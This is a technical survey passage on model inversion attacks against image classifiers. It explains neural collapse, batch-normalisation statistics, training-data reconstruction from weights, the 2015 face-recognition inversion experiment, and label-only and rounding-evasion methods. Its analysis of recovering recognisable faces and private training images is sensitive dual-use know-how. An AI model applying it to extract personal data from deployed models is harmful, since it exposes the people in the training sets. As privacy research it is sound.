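For image classifiers, the theorem requires only balanced classes and distinct training images, so it would hold even if the labels were random. Collapse is therefore not evidence that a network has found anything the images of a class have in common. The theorem also describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach, and for blocks with two linear layers it requires a penalty that weakens with depth. Still, in experiments on networks of 2 to 34 blocks trained by gradient descent, collapse became stronger with depth.

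Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, studied the training of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. They assumed that inputs from the same class correlate positively and inputs from different classes negatively. In the limit of long training, all the features of a class point in the same direction, but their lengths differ. A feature's length depends on the image only through the image's projection onto an input direction $u_k$, the direction that maximizes the smallest projection among the class's training images.

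The direction $u_k$ can differ from the direction of the class mean. Suppose a class has nine images at (1, 0) and one at (0.6, 0.8). Their mean points 4.8 degrees above the horizontal axis, but $u_k$ points 26.6 degrees above it, halfway between the two kinds of image, because repeating an image doesn't change $u_k$. So the weights in the last layer line up with feature means, while the pixel direction behind those features depends as much on the one unusual image as on the nine identical ones.

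Collapse also depends on the optimiser. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found across about 3,900 training runs that collapse needed weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. In collapse, the class weight vectors match the centred class means, which sum to zero, so the weight vectors must sum to zero too. A plain gradient step cannot change their sum, because the errors $t_c - p_c$ add up to zero over the classes, but weight decay shrinks it towards zero.

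AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, rescales each weight's gradient separately, which breaks the cancellation. It also applies weight decay outside the rescaling. In one comparison on pictures of clothing, the mismatch between weights and class means started at about 1.4 and fell to 0.35 with stochastic gradient descent and 0.29 with Adam, but only to 0.78 with AdamW. The spread of features within each class still fell by 97 per cent with AdamW. An AdamW-trained model may therefore gather each class's features tightly while its weight vectors only roughly indicate where those features are.

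### From a feature mean back to an image

Even a perfectly stored feature mean does not determine an image. Take a two-pixel "portrait" that is (1, 0) when the person faces left and (0, 1) when the person faces right. A network can recognise both with the feature

$$h(x) = \max(x_1 - x_2,\,0) + \max(x_2 - x_1,\,0) = |x_1 - x_2| .$$

Both portraits give $h = 1$, so the class's mean feature is 1 and within-class variability has collapsed completely. The mean image, (0.5, 0.5), gives $h = 0$. An attacker who had the exact pixel average of the person's photographs would therefore get the lowest possible value of the feature that identifies the person.

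The reverse direction also fails, because (5, 4) and (−3, −2) also give $h = 1$. The ambiguity is much greater in a real network. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, turns 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 features, so around any image there are at least 148,480 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the features the same. Some of the images with the right features may look like the person, but most will not.

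### The class weight vector as a target

Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, built an attack on the idea that $w_k$ can stand in for the private features of class $k$. Earlier attacks minimised cross-entropy, which can fall just because the other classes' logits do. The image then becomes less like other people without becoming more like the target. The new loss keeps only the target's logit, as Simonyan and colleagues had done for their class images:

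$$L_{\text{logit}} = -\,w_k^\top h(x) + \lambda\,\|h(x) - h_{\text{reg}}\|^2 .$$

The second term stops the search from simply making the features larger. Its reference point $h_{\text{reg}}$ comes from public images, since the attacker has no private ones.

If the attacker could choose the features freely, setting the derivative to zero would give

$$h = h_{\text{reg}} + \frac{w_k}{2\lambda} .$$

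Under neural collapse, $w_k$ is a multiple of $\mu_k - \mu_G$. If the public reference is close to $\mu_G$, the target lies on the line from the global mean through the class mean, and a suitable $\lambda$ puts it on the class mean. The public images thus supply the component shared by all classes, which the class weights lack. Nguyen and colleagues justify their method less formally, by where reconstructions fall among the private features, but self-duality would explain why it works.

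They added the loss to three existing attacks. GMI is the attack from *The Secret Revealer*, KEDMI trains its image generator with help from the attacked model, and VMI searches for a whole distribution of latent codes. All three targeted face recognisers trained on celebrity photographs. The table gives attack accuracy in per cent:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | Cross-entropy with imitation models | Logit loss with imitation models |
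|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 30.6 | 78.5 | 61.2 | 82.4 |
| KEDMI | 80.5 | 92.5 | 84.7 | 92.9 |
| VMI | 60.0 | 68.3 | 64.2 | 74.9 |

The reconstructions also moved closer to the nearest private photograph, as measured in the evaluation classifier's features. The gain also held when KEDMI's public faces came from a different collection, with accuracy rising from 52.9 to 67.7 per cent. Against a model trained with BiDO, a defence against inversion, GMI's accuracy rose from 5.2 to 55.8 per cent.

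This is good evidence that the class weight vector is a useful target, but weaker evidence that it equals the private class mean. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as confidence approaches one and the logit gradient does not, so part of the gain could come from the search continuing to update when cross-entropy would have stalled.

The imitation models in the table address the problem that many images share one feature vector. Of 1,500 KEDMI reconstructions, 26.7 per cent had a low loss on the attacked model but a high loss on a second face recogniser, because they had matched quirks of the attacked model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained up to three further networks on public images to copy the attacked model's outputs, and searched for an image with a low loss on all of the networks. An image that matches one network's quirks is less likely to have a low loss on several others.

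### Averages in batch normalisation layers

Some networks contain feature averages in the most literal sense. Batch normalisation is a type of layer that rescales each feature during training, using the mean and variance of that feature over the current batch of images. At test time there may be only one image, so the layer needs fixed values instead. It gets them by updating a running average at each training step,

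$$\hat m \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\hat m + \rho\, m_{\text{batch}},$$

with a small $\rho$ such as 0.1, and it does the same for the variance. Anyone who downloads the finished model gets these numbers along with the weights.

DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues introduced in *Dreaming to Distill* (2020), uses them to synthesise images without any training data. It adjusts a batch of images to lower the cross-entropy for chosen classes plus a penalty

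$$\sum_l \big\|m_l(\hat x) - \hat m_l\big\|^2 + \big\|v_l(\hat x) - \hat v_l\big\|^2,$$

where $m_l$ and $v_l$ are the mean and variance of the synthetic batch's features in layer $l$, and $\hat m_l$ and $\hat v_l$ are the stored values. On classifiers of everyday photographs, this produced recognisable objects where plain gradient search gives mostly texture.

Batch normalisation stores values averaged over all classes, so they contain nothing specific to one person or object. They describe what the training images share, which the class weights leave out. An attacker can therefore recover some of this shared information from the model instead of from public data. This works only for networks with batch normalisation. Transformers usually have layer normalisation, which computes its statistics for each input and stores none.

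### The first layer is a mixture of training inputs

At the other end of the network, the argument from the linear classifier carries over almost unchanged. Unit $j$ of a fully connected first layer computes $w_j^\top x + b_j$ and applies a non-linear function. Let $\delta_j$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to that sum. By the chain rule, $\nabla_{w_j} L = \delta_j\,x$, so each training image changes the unit's weights by a multiple of itself. After $T$ steps,

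$$w_j = w_j^{0} + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_{ij}\,x_i, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\delta_{ij}^{(s)},$$

where $w_j^0$ is the random starting value and $\delta_{ij}^{(s)}$ is the derivative for image $i$ at step $s$. The depth of the network affects only the multipliers.

The attacker's input gradient passes through the same weights:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_j \delta_j(x)\,w_j = \sum_j \delta_j(x)\,w_j^0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_j \delta_j(x)\,\alpha_{ij}\Big)x_i .$$

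Every step of the search therefore adds a weighted sum of training images to the attacker's picture, plus noise from the network's random initial weights. Weight decay removes this noise slowly during training. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, each training step shrinks it by 0.005 per cent, so about 5 per cent remains after 60,000 steps.

This version of the storage claim has little content when the training set is large. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 pixel values each, so practically any picture, including pure noise, is a weighted sum of them. The formula restricts the gradient only if there are fewer images than pixel values. It restricts the gradient even less in a convolutional network, because the first layer's filters are mixtures of small patches. A 3 × 3 colour filter has only 27 numbers, which is too few to depict a face.

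The weights look mixed when displayed as images. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* examined the 1,000 first-layer units of fully connected networks trained on only 500 images. At most three or four of the units had weights that resembled a training image.

### Class means come first

The mixtures start out close to class means and become more complicated later. To see why, take two balanced classes and a network with one output and one hidden layer of smooth units $\phi$. The update for unit $j$ is proportional to $a_j\sum_i e_i\,\phi'(w_j^\top x_i)\,x_i$, where $e_i$ is the error on image $i$ and $a_j$ is the unit's output weight. If the weights start small, $\phi'$ has a Taylor expansion around zero:

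$$\Delta w_j \;\propto\; a_j\Big[\phi'(0)\sum_i e_i x_i \;+\; \phi''(0)\Big(\sum_i e_i x_i x_i^\top\Big) w_j + \dots\Big].$$

At the start, all errors have the same size and differ only in sign between the classes, so $\sum_i e_i x_i$ is proportional to the difference between the class means of the raw inputs. The next term contains the classes' second moments, which describe how pixels vary together, but it is small while $w_j$ is small. This term and later ones contribute more as the weights grow.

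Min and colleagues describe the same early phase for ReLU units. The weights stay small for a time that grows with the logarithm of one over their starting size. During this time, each unit's weight vector turns towards a sum of the training inputs that activate it, with inputs from one class added and inputs from the other subtracted.

Two experimental papers found this order in real image classifiers. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2023), Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt replaced the images of each class with random samples from simpler distributions and trained networks on them. One version kept little more than the class means, and another kept the means and covariances. Early in training, these networks did about as well on real photographs as a network trained on the real images. They then fell behind, starting with those trained on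 the version with the least information.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones that matched each class only in low-order statistics, such as means and covariances. The networks learned to classify the artificial images early in training and later lost the ability. They also edited real images so that one class took on the low-order statistics of another. Networks early in training put the edited images in the new class, which is direct evidence that class statistics drove their decisions at that stage.

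The loss of this ability is a problem for the standard explanation, because an attacker normally attacks a fully trained model, and in such a model the match to the class mean no longer determines the decision. The explanation fits both deep networks and linear classifiers better when they have been trained only briefly.

### Single training images

Weights can also hold individual images in recoverable form. The attack in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* relies on a deep version of the maximum-margin result. Take two classes labelled $y_i = \pm 1$ and a network with output $\Phi$, and let $g(x) = \nabla_\theta\Phi(x)$ be the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. Long training without a penalty leads to weights that satisfy

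$$\theta \;\propto\; \lambda_1 y_1\, g(x_1) + \dots + \lambda_n y_n\, g(x_n),$$

where no $\lambda_i$ is negative. Only images on the margin, those with the smallest lead, have $\lambda_i > 0$. In a linear model $g(x)$ is the image itself, which gives back the weighted sum of support vectors. The attacker knows $\theta$, guesses a set of images and coefficients, and adjusts them by gradient descent until the two sides agree.

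One attack recovered dozens of slightly noisy but unmistakable training images from networks trained on 500 images. Ordinary model inversion on the same networks produced blurred class representatives. The same weights can therefore yield either individual training examples or something like a class average, depending on which equation the attacker solves.

Most of the networks had three fully connected layers and were trained to separate animals from vehicles or odd digits from even ones, using 50 to 1,000 images and usually a million passes over them. The first layer started from unusually small random weights, and standard initial weights gave poorer reconstructions.

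The size of the training set matters because each weight gives the attack one equation, while each pixel value is an unknown. The main network has about 4.1 million weights, and so 4.1 million equations. A set of 500 colour images has 1.5 million unknowns, but a set of 50,000 would have 154 million. *ImpMIA* (2025) puts the limit of such attacks at a few thousand examples and mostly simple networks. Later work stays within that scale. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) shows that reconstruction quality rises with network width for 100 examples, and *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026) uses 500 training images.

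Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique answer. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out what the equations determine in a network with one hidden layer whose units raise their input to a power. With linear units, the equations fix only the weighted sum $\sum_i\lambda_i y_i x_i$, so the attacker can recover only a mixture of images. With squared units, they fix only the second moments. With cubes or higher powers, they can fix the individual margin images if these are linearly independent and the layer is wide enough. The paper calls the required width moderate, but for cubic units it is $d(d+1)/2$, or 4.7 million units for CIFAR-10 images.

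For ReLU networks, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that the answer is not unique. Suppose two training images have the same label and activate the same hidden units. In a network with one hidden layer, $\nabla_\theta\Phi$ is then a linear function of the image, apart from a constant, so

$$\lambda_1\nabla_\theta\Phi(x_1) + \lambda_2\nabla_\theta\Phi(x_2) = (\lambda_1+\lambda_2)\,\nabla_\theta\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}\right).$$

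The weighted average of the two images satisfies the equations exactly as well as the originals do. The attacker can also split one image into two. If the training images do not span the pixel space, these two images can be arbitrarily far from any real image.

Refael and colleagues varied what the attacker knew about the range of the data. They trained a network on 500 random points on a sphere and started the attack from spheres of different sizes. All runs fitted the equations about equally well, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting radius moved away from the true radius. They then added a secret constant to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 training images. With a shift of 0.5, the attack returned what looked like averages of several training images, and with a shift of 5 it failed.

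Refael and colleagues conclude that the margin conditions alone need not leak training data, and that better-trained networks are harder to attack. In the 2022 experiments, longer training had helped the attacker. The two results are compatible because the earlier attacker knew the pixel range, while the new theorems assume no such knowledge. In practice, almost anyone who attacks an image classifier knows this range, so the new results weaken the theory behind the attack more than they reduce the danger. A secret shift might protect a model, but Refael and colleagues concede that an attacker may be able to work it out from the weights.

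## How the loss becomes a direction in the input

An attacker who searches by gradient descent recovers only the part of a model's stored information that appears in the input gradient. For a linear classifier, the formula for this gradient is short, and it explains why the search produces an image resembling the class and why it continues past the class average.

### The gradient compares the target with its rivals

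The attacker wants to raise the logarithm of the confidence in a target class $c$,

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}.$$

As in the derivation of the training update, a small rise in the logit $z_k$ raises the second term at the rate $p_k$. Each logit changes with the image at the rate $\nabla_x z_k$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x \log p_c = \nabla_x z_c - \sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k \nabla_x z_k = \sum_{k \ne c} p_k\,(\nabla_x z_c - \nabla_x z_k).$$

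The middle expression is the target logit's gradient minus the confidence-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. The last expression follows because the confidences add up to one. In it, each rival class contributes the target logit's gradient minus its own logit's gradient, weighted by the model's current confidence in that rival.

In a linear classifier, $\nabla_x z_k$ is the weight vector $w_k$. For the three people with confidences of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, an attacker who targets the first person adds a multiple of $0.33\,w_1 - 0.24\,w_2 - 0.09\,w_3$ to the picture. The coefficients are the same three errors that appeared in training, where each one multiplied the photograph to give the update to that person's weight vector.

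At the start of a search, the model's confidences are usually all near $1/C$, so the gradient is close to $w_c$ minus the average of all the weight vectors. If training started from zero weights, that average stays zero because the errors on each image sum to zero across the classes. The first step then adds the target's weights to the input, scaled by the step size.

Later steps mix the same weight vectors in other proportions. If one look-alike holds most of the remaining confidence, the step points almost along $w_c - w_k$ for that person, and the picture acquires whatever separates the two faces. After any number of steps the picture is

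$$x = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{C} \beta_k w_k, \qquad \beta_c > 0, \quad \beta_k < 0 \text{ for } k \ne c, \quad \sum_k \beta_k = 0 .$$

With 40 classes, the picture can therefore differ from its starting point in at most 39 independent directions, even if it has ten thousand pixels.

In a deep network, $\nabla_x z_k$ depends on the current image. Simonyan and colleagues describe it as the weight vector of a linear classifier that approximates the network only near that image. Each step therefore adds a little of a template to the image, and the next step may add a different one.

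### Confidence, its logarithm or the raw logit

Some attacks raise the confidence itself instead of its logarithm. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla_x p_c = p_c \nabla_x \log p_c$, so the direction is the same and only the length changes. Taking out the common factor shows by how much:

$$\nabla_x \log p_c = (1-p_c)\Big(\nabla_x z_c - \sum_{k \ne c} \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}\nabla_x z_k\Big).$$

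The bracket compares the target with an average of its rivals. The factor in front of it is $1-p_c$ for the logarithm and $p_c(1-p_c)$ for the raw confidence:

| Confidence in the target | Factor for log-confidence | Factor for raw confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.025 (chance with 40 classes) | 0.975 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

An attacker who uses raw confidence and a fixed step size therefore starts very slowly when the target is unlikely. Near a confidence of one, progress slows with both raw confidence and cross-entropy. *Softmax forever, or why I like softmax* (Cho, 2025), a blog post about training, describes this as an advantage because the learning signal disappears as the prediction approaches the label. The slowdown is less useful to an attacker, and *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial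 Network* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces cross-entropy with a loss on the logits to avoid it.

Raising the target's logit alone avoids both factors. Simonyan and colleagues also tried raising the confidence, but the resulting images were less distinct. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a guide to making such images, also reports better results with the logit. It suggests that the search may raise confidence mainly by suppressing the other classes, or that the softmax may be hard to optimise through. Using the logarithm of the confidence removes the factor $p_c$, but the guide reports no visible improvement from this, so the slow start is probably not the main problem.

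### The search passes the class mean

The two-pixel classifier shows where the climb leads. Its class means over raw inputs are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and training moves its weights along (1, −1) for class 1 and (−1, 1) for class 2. Suppose training has reached $w_1 = (2, -2)$ and $w_2 = (-2, 2)$. With two classes, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out, the softmax reduces to the logistic function of the difference between the logits. Here that gives

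$$p_1(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4(x_1-x_2)}}, \qquad \nabla_x \log p_1 = (1-p_1)\,(4, -4).$$

The attacker starts from grey, (0.5, 0.5), uses a step size of 0.05, and keeps both pixels between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The first step moves the image by (0.1, −0.1). The later steps go the same way but get shorter:

| Image | Steps taken | Confidence in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), grey | 0 | 0.50 |
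| (0.6, 0.4) | 1 | 0.69 |
| (0.8, 0.2), the class mean | just under 7 | 0.92 |
| (1, 0), the corner | about 35 | 0.98 |

The search continues past the class mean because the gradient there still points along (1, −1). It ends only when the pixels cannot become brighter than white or darker than black, so the final image exaggerates the class, with more contrast than its average member. The slope claim is therefore correct about confidence rising from grey towards the class mean, but confidence keeps rising beyond the mean, as it did in the one-pixel example with two bell curves.

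An attacker who wants the class mean has to stop the search at the right point, and the model's output is a poor guide to where that is. Suppose the search stops at a confidence of 0.9. With the weights above and small steps, it ends at about (0.77, 0.23), close to the class mean. If the weights were ten times larger, the model would make the same decisions, but the search would end at (0.53, 0.47), which is hard to tell from grey. After one training step, when the weights are (0.15, −0.15), the confidence at the corner is only 0.57, so the search never reaches 0.9.

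Using a penalty leads to the same difficulty. If the attacker maximises $z_1 - \lambda\|x - g\|^2$, where $g$ is the grey image, the best picture is $g + w_1/(2\lambda)$. This is the class mean for $\lambda = 3.3$, the corner for $\lambda = 2$ and a faint (0.6, 0.4) for $\lambda = 10$. To choose $\lambda$, the attacker has to know how much contrast real images have, which is a simple image prior.

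The search also doesn't change what the classes have in common. If a third pixel had a brightness of 0.9 in every training image, its weights for the two classes would stay equal, so its entry in the gradient would be zero and it would keep its starting value of 0.5. Simonyan and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting the training set's mean from every image before training, starting the search from an all-zero image, and adding the mean back at the end.

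### High confidence far from the data

In networks with ReLU units, the climb past the data can continue without limit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number $\alpha$ brings the confidence in some class arbitrarily close to one. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and its logits are linear functions of the input within each. As $\alpha$ grows, the input moves along a straight line and eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the largest logit and the others grows linearly with $\alpha$. The proof requires only that no two classes' logits have the same slope in that region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

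Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem, which needs unbounded inputs, does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested images within the pixel limits. They scaled up each image of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9 per cent, then clipped the pixels back to the range from 0 to 1. Across four datasets of digits and small photographs, between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of the clipped images still had a confidence above 95 per cent. For CIFAR-10 the median scaling factor was 8.1, at which clipping sets about 88 per cent of uniform random pixel values to full brightness.

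A gradient search makes this easier still. Hein and colleagues started from noise and let the search change each pixel by at most 0.3, which raised the average confidence to 1.000 on all four datasets. The images they show contain nothing that looks like a digit or an object.

They then trained networks to have low confidence on noise and on the worst images near it. On CIFAR-10, the average confidence that the same search could reach fell from 1.000 to 0.112, close to the 0.1 of a blind guess among ten classes. Test error hardly changed, from 8.87 to 8.44 per cent. Two networks can therefore be about equally accurate on real photographs but have very different slopes away from them, where an attacker who starts from noise or a blank image begins.

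The unlimited climb also depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues compare ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which score an input by adding up bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples. Far from the examples, the bumps vanish and every class gets about the same confidence, so a search for high confidence on such a model eventually has to turn back towards the data.

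### The face experiment

In a 2015 attack, Fredrikson and colleagues applied this search to real face classifiers. They used the AT&T Laboratories Cambridge face database, which holds ten black-and-white photographs each of 40 people, with varied lighting and expressions, some with glasses and some without. They used seven photographs of each person for training and three for validation. Each image has about 10,300 pixels.

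They trained three models. The first was softmax regression, the linear classifier of the earlier sections. The second had a hidden layer of 3,000 sigmoid units, which squeeze their input smoothly into the range from 0 to 1. The third was a stacked denoising autoencoder with hidden layers of 1,000 and 300 units. An autoencoder learns to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it, and this model classified faces from the codes.

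For a target name $c$, the attack minimises the loss $1 - p_c(x)$. It starts from an all-black image and takes up to 5,000 steps with a step size of 0.1. It stops early if the loss is no lower than at any of the previous 100 steps, or if it falls below a threshold, and returns the image with the lowest loss. The printed threshold of 0.99 does not fit this loss, because an image with a chance-level confidence of 1/40 is already below it, at 0.975. Fredrikson and colleagues computed the gradient symbolically from the weights, though on softmax regression a numerical estimate from the confidences gave pictures that looked identical.

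For the autoencoder network, they searched over the first layer's codes instead of pixels. After every step, they decoded the current code into an image, denoised and sharpened it, and encoded it again. This kept the images closer to real photographs and was an early, hand-designed image prior.

| Model | Validation error | Average steps | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 s |
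| One hidden layer | 4.2% | 3,096.3 | 1,298.7 s |
| Autoencoder network | 3.3% | 4,728.5 | 692.5 s |

To judge the reconstructions, Fredrikson and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a reconstruction and five photographs, and either picked the matching person or answered that the person was absent. The target appeared in 80 per cent of the trials. The target's photograph came from the validation set, so workers could not succeed just by spotting a copied training photograph. Three workers judged each case.

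Softmax regression gave the best results, with 75 per cent of all answers correct and up to 87 per cent when the target was present. The other two models did worse, but were still at least twice as accurate as guessing among six answers. The hidden-layer model's pictures showed a faint outline of the face, and the autoencoder's were even blurrier.

The paper's introduction also reports close to 95 per cent accuracy for skilled workers on the softmax pictures. Workers counted as skilled only if they had completed at least five tasks and got at least 75 per cent of them right, and selecting them by score raises the reported accuracy. The task was also easier than naming a stranger, since the four wrong faces were random and glasses or a beard might be enough to identify the right one. Even so, 75 per cent accuracy on pictures made from a name and a model is strong evidence that the weights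 of the linear classifier contained recognisable faces.

### Why the more accurate models gave worse pictures

The less accurate models produced better pictures, but their error rates correspond to only 9, 5 and 4 mistakes on 120 validation photographs. The models differed far more in how their input gradients behave. The result is therefore weak evidence that accuracy protects privacy, and weak evidence against the argument in *The Secret Revealer* that more predictive models leak more.

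Softmax regression suits the search well because every step combines the same 40 weight vectors. Training also stopped once performance on the training set had not improved for 100 iterations, which favoured weights close to the class means. The search took fewer than six steps on average, which fits this account, since it only had to add a suitable amount of a picture that the weights already contained.

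A hidden layer improves accuracy by letting the class score depend on more than one template, as with the feature $|x_1 - x_2|$ from the earlier two-pixel "portrait". At the grey image midway between the two poses, both of the feature's ReLU units are off and the gradient is zero, so an attacker who starts there has no direction to follow. Real networks rarely have a zero gradient, but their local template changes as the image changes, so several thousand small steps along different templates may not add up to one clear face.

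Randomness left over from the initial weights probably makes this worse. Softmax regression can start from zero weights, but a hidden layer needs random ones, because units that start identical would all learn the same thing. Training adds only multiples of the 280 training photographs to the first layer's weights, so the random starting weights never change in at least 10,000 of the roughly 10,300 directions in image space.

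Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out what this does to the input gradient. They studied a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units and a standard random start, in which only the first layer learns. If the data leave $\ell$ of $d$ directions unused and $k$ units are active, then with high probability the part of the gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

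$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}} .$$

This is about 0.49 with half the units active and the dimensions of the face data. The number is only a guide because the face network had sigmoid units and perhaps a different random start, but the frozen weights do not depend on the type of unit. At every step, these directions add noise unrelated to any face to the attacker's picture.

Melamed and colleagues also found that smaller starting weights or a strong enough L2 penalty reduce the effect. The networks in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* had unusually small starting weights, which may explain why ordinary inversion produced similar blurred images from many random starts rather than noise.

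The search was also poorly matched to the deeper models. Its cost function uses raw confidence, so with 40 people the gradient starts about 40 times shorter than it would with log-confidence, and each sigmoid unit shrinks the gradient passing back through it by a further factor of at least four. Searches on the autoencoder network used an average of 4,728.5 of the 5,000 steps allowed, so most of them probably reached the limit or came close. Some of the blurred faces may therefore be unfinished, and the denoising filter applied at every step could have added to the blur. The experiment changed the architecture, the search space and the image processing together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

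Later researchers judged the results on neural networks more harshly than Fredrikson and colleagues did. *The Secret Revealer* describes earlier attempts to invert even simple neural networks as failures. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, report that the 2015 method produced low-resolution greyscale images of faces from shallow models but performs poorly on deep networks trained on colour photographs.

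## Whether the attacker needs a differentiable model

The 2015 face attack follows the input gradient, but Fredrikson and colleagues' attack on softmax regression worked just as well when they estimated the gradient from the confidences alone. Their statement that the classifier "must be differentiable for the attack to succeed" therefore mixes two conditions, that the model's output has a slope and that the attacker can compute it, and later attacks require neither.

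### The cost of a numerical gradient

To estimate the derivative for pixel $j$, the attacker brightens that pixel a little, then darkens it by the same amount, and compares the two confidences:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{p_c(x + h e_j) - p_c(x - h e_j)}{2h},$$

where $e_j$ is 1 at pixel $j$ and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ is a small number. This takes two queries per pixel. The face images have 10,304 pixels, so one step of the search needs 20,608 queries. An attacker who holds the weights gets the same gradient for about the cost of a few evaluations of the model.

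Fredrikson and colleagues report about 70 milliseconds per query, so each step with numerical gradients would take 24 minutes. The search on the hidden-layer network took 3,096 steps with exact gradients. The same number of steps with numerical gradients would need 64 million queries and 52 days for a single face, and the autoencoder network would need 79 days. They give a range of 50 to 80 days but did not run the experiment. With numerical gradients, the attack on softmax regression took only about a minute, partly because its search ends within six steps. By the same arithmetic, each query to that model must have taken about half a millisecond.

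Against softmax regression, an attacker who sees all the confidences can do better still. The ratio of two confidences cancels the softmax's denominator, so

$$\log\frac{p_c(x)}{p_k(x)} = (w_c - w_k)^\top x + b_c - b_k .$$

One query with a black image gives the constants, and one more query per pixel gives the weight differences for every pair of classes. After 10,305 queries, half the number needed for a single numerical gradient, the attacker can compute every later gradient exactly.

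### Rounding the confidences

Both methods depend on small differences between confidences, so rounding the confidences might be an easy defence. Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the softmax model's confidences to multiples of 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 and repeated the numerical attack. At 0.05 the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image.

For example, the two-pixel classifier from the previous section has a confidence of 0.50 in class 1 at the grey image, and changing the first pixel by 0.01 in either direction gives 0.51 or 0.49. Both round to 0.50 at the nearest 0.05, so the estimated derivative is zero. In a face model, a single pixel affects the confidence far less. With 40 people, chance confidence is 0.025. Rounded to the nearest 0.1, that is zero, and so are the confidences for all similar images.

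Larger probes get around the rounding. If the attacker brightens one pixel by 0.05 and darkens the other by 0.05, the confidence rises to 0.60, and the change is still visible after rounding. Fredrikson and colleagues had not tested attacks adapted to their defence, so the experiment shows that rounding stops tiny one-pixel probes but is weak evidence that it stops inversion.

### What labels reveal about distance

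A predicted label is the extreme case of rounding. It changes only when the image crosses a decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie for the highest score, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Fredrikson and colleagues wrote that recovering a face from labels alone "would seem impossible".

It is possible because an average of labels does have a slope. Suppose the attacker adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times and counts how often the label changes. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance $d$, the share of changed labels is

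$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the two-pixel example, noise of 0.3 changes the label of the class mean, (0.8, 0.2), in 7.9 per cent of trials. That puts the boundary 0.42 away, which is correct.

In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) use this distance to recover the hidden confidence. In a two-class linear model, the distance times the length of the weight vector is the difference between the logits. Here that is 0.42 × 5.66 = 2.4, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.92. The attacker can't work out the length from the labels, because doubling all the weights changes no label. Ye and colleagues take it from a classifier the attacker trains on other images of the same class, then train another network to turn confidences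 into pictures. In their face example, the attacker already has profile photographs of the people, so the result is weak evidence about what an attacker could do with only a name.

### Moving away from the boundary

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses boundary distance to guide a search that needs no pictures of the target. The attack, BREP-MI, searches the latent codes of an image generator for the image furthest from any boundary of the target's class. The generator is trained on public faces, and none of the private people appear in that public set.

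The attacker draws random codes until the model labels one of the resulting images as the target. The attack then queries 32 random points on a sphere of radius 2 around that code. If the model labels any of these points as someone else, the attack averages their directions and moves the code the opposite way, undoing the move if the new image is no longer labelled as the target. If the model labels all 32 points as the target, the attack enlarges the sphere by 30 per cent. It stops after 1,000 failed attempts at one radius and returns the centre of the largest sphere on which all 32 points were labelled as the target.

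With two classes and a flat boundary, this recovers the direction of the gradient. A circle of radius 0.5 around (0.8, 0.2) crosses the two-pixel boundary, and the points beyond it form an arc centred on the direction (−1, 1). Their average lies in that direction, so the attacker moves the opposite way, along (1, −1), exactly as a white-box attacker would. Kahla and colleagues prove a more general bound, in which the estimate improves as the radius grows. For curved boundaries, it improves only up to a certain radius.

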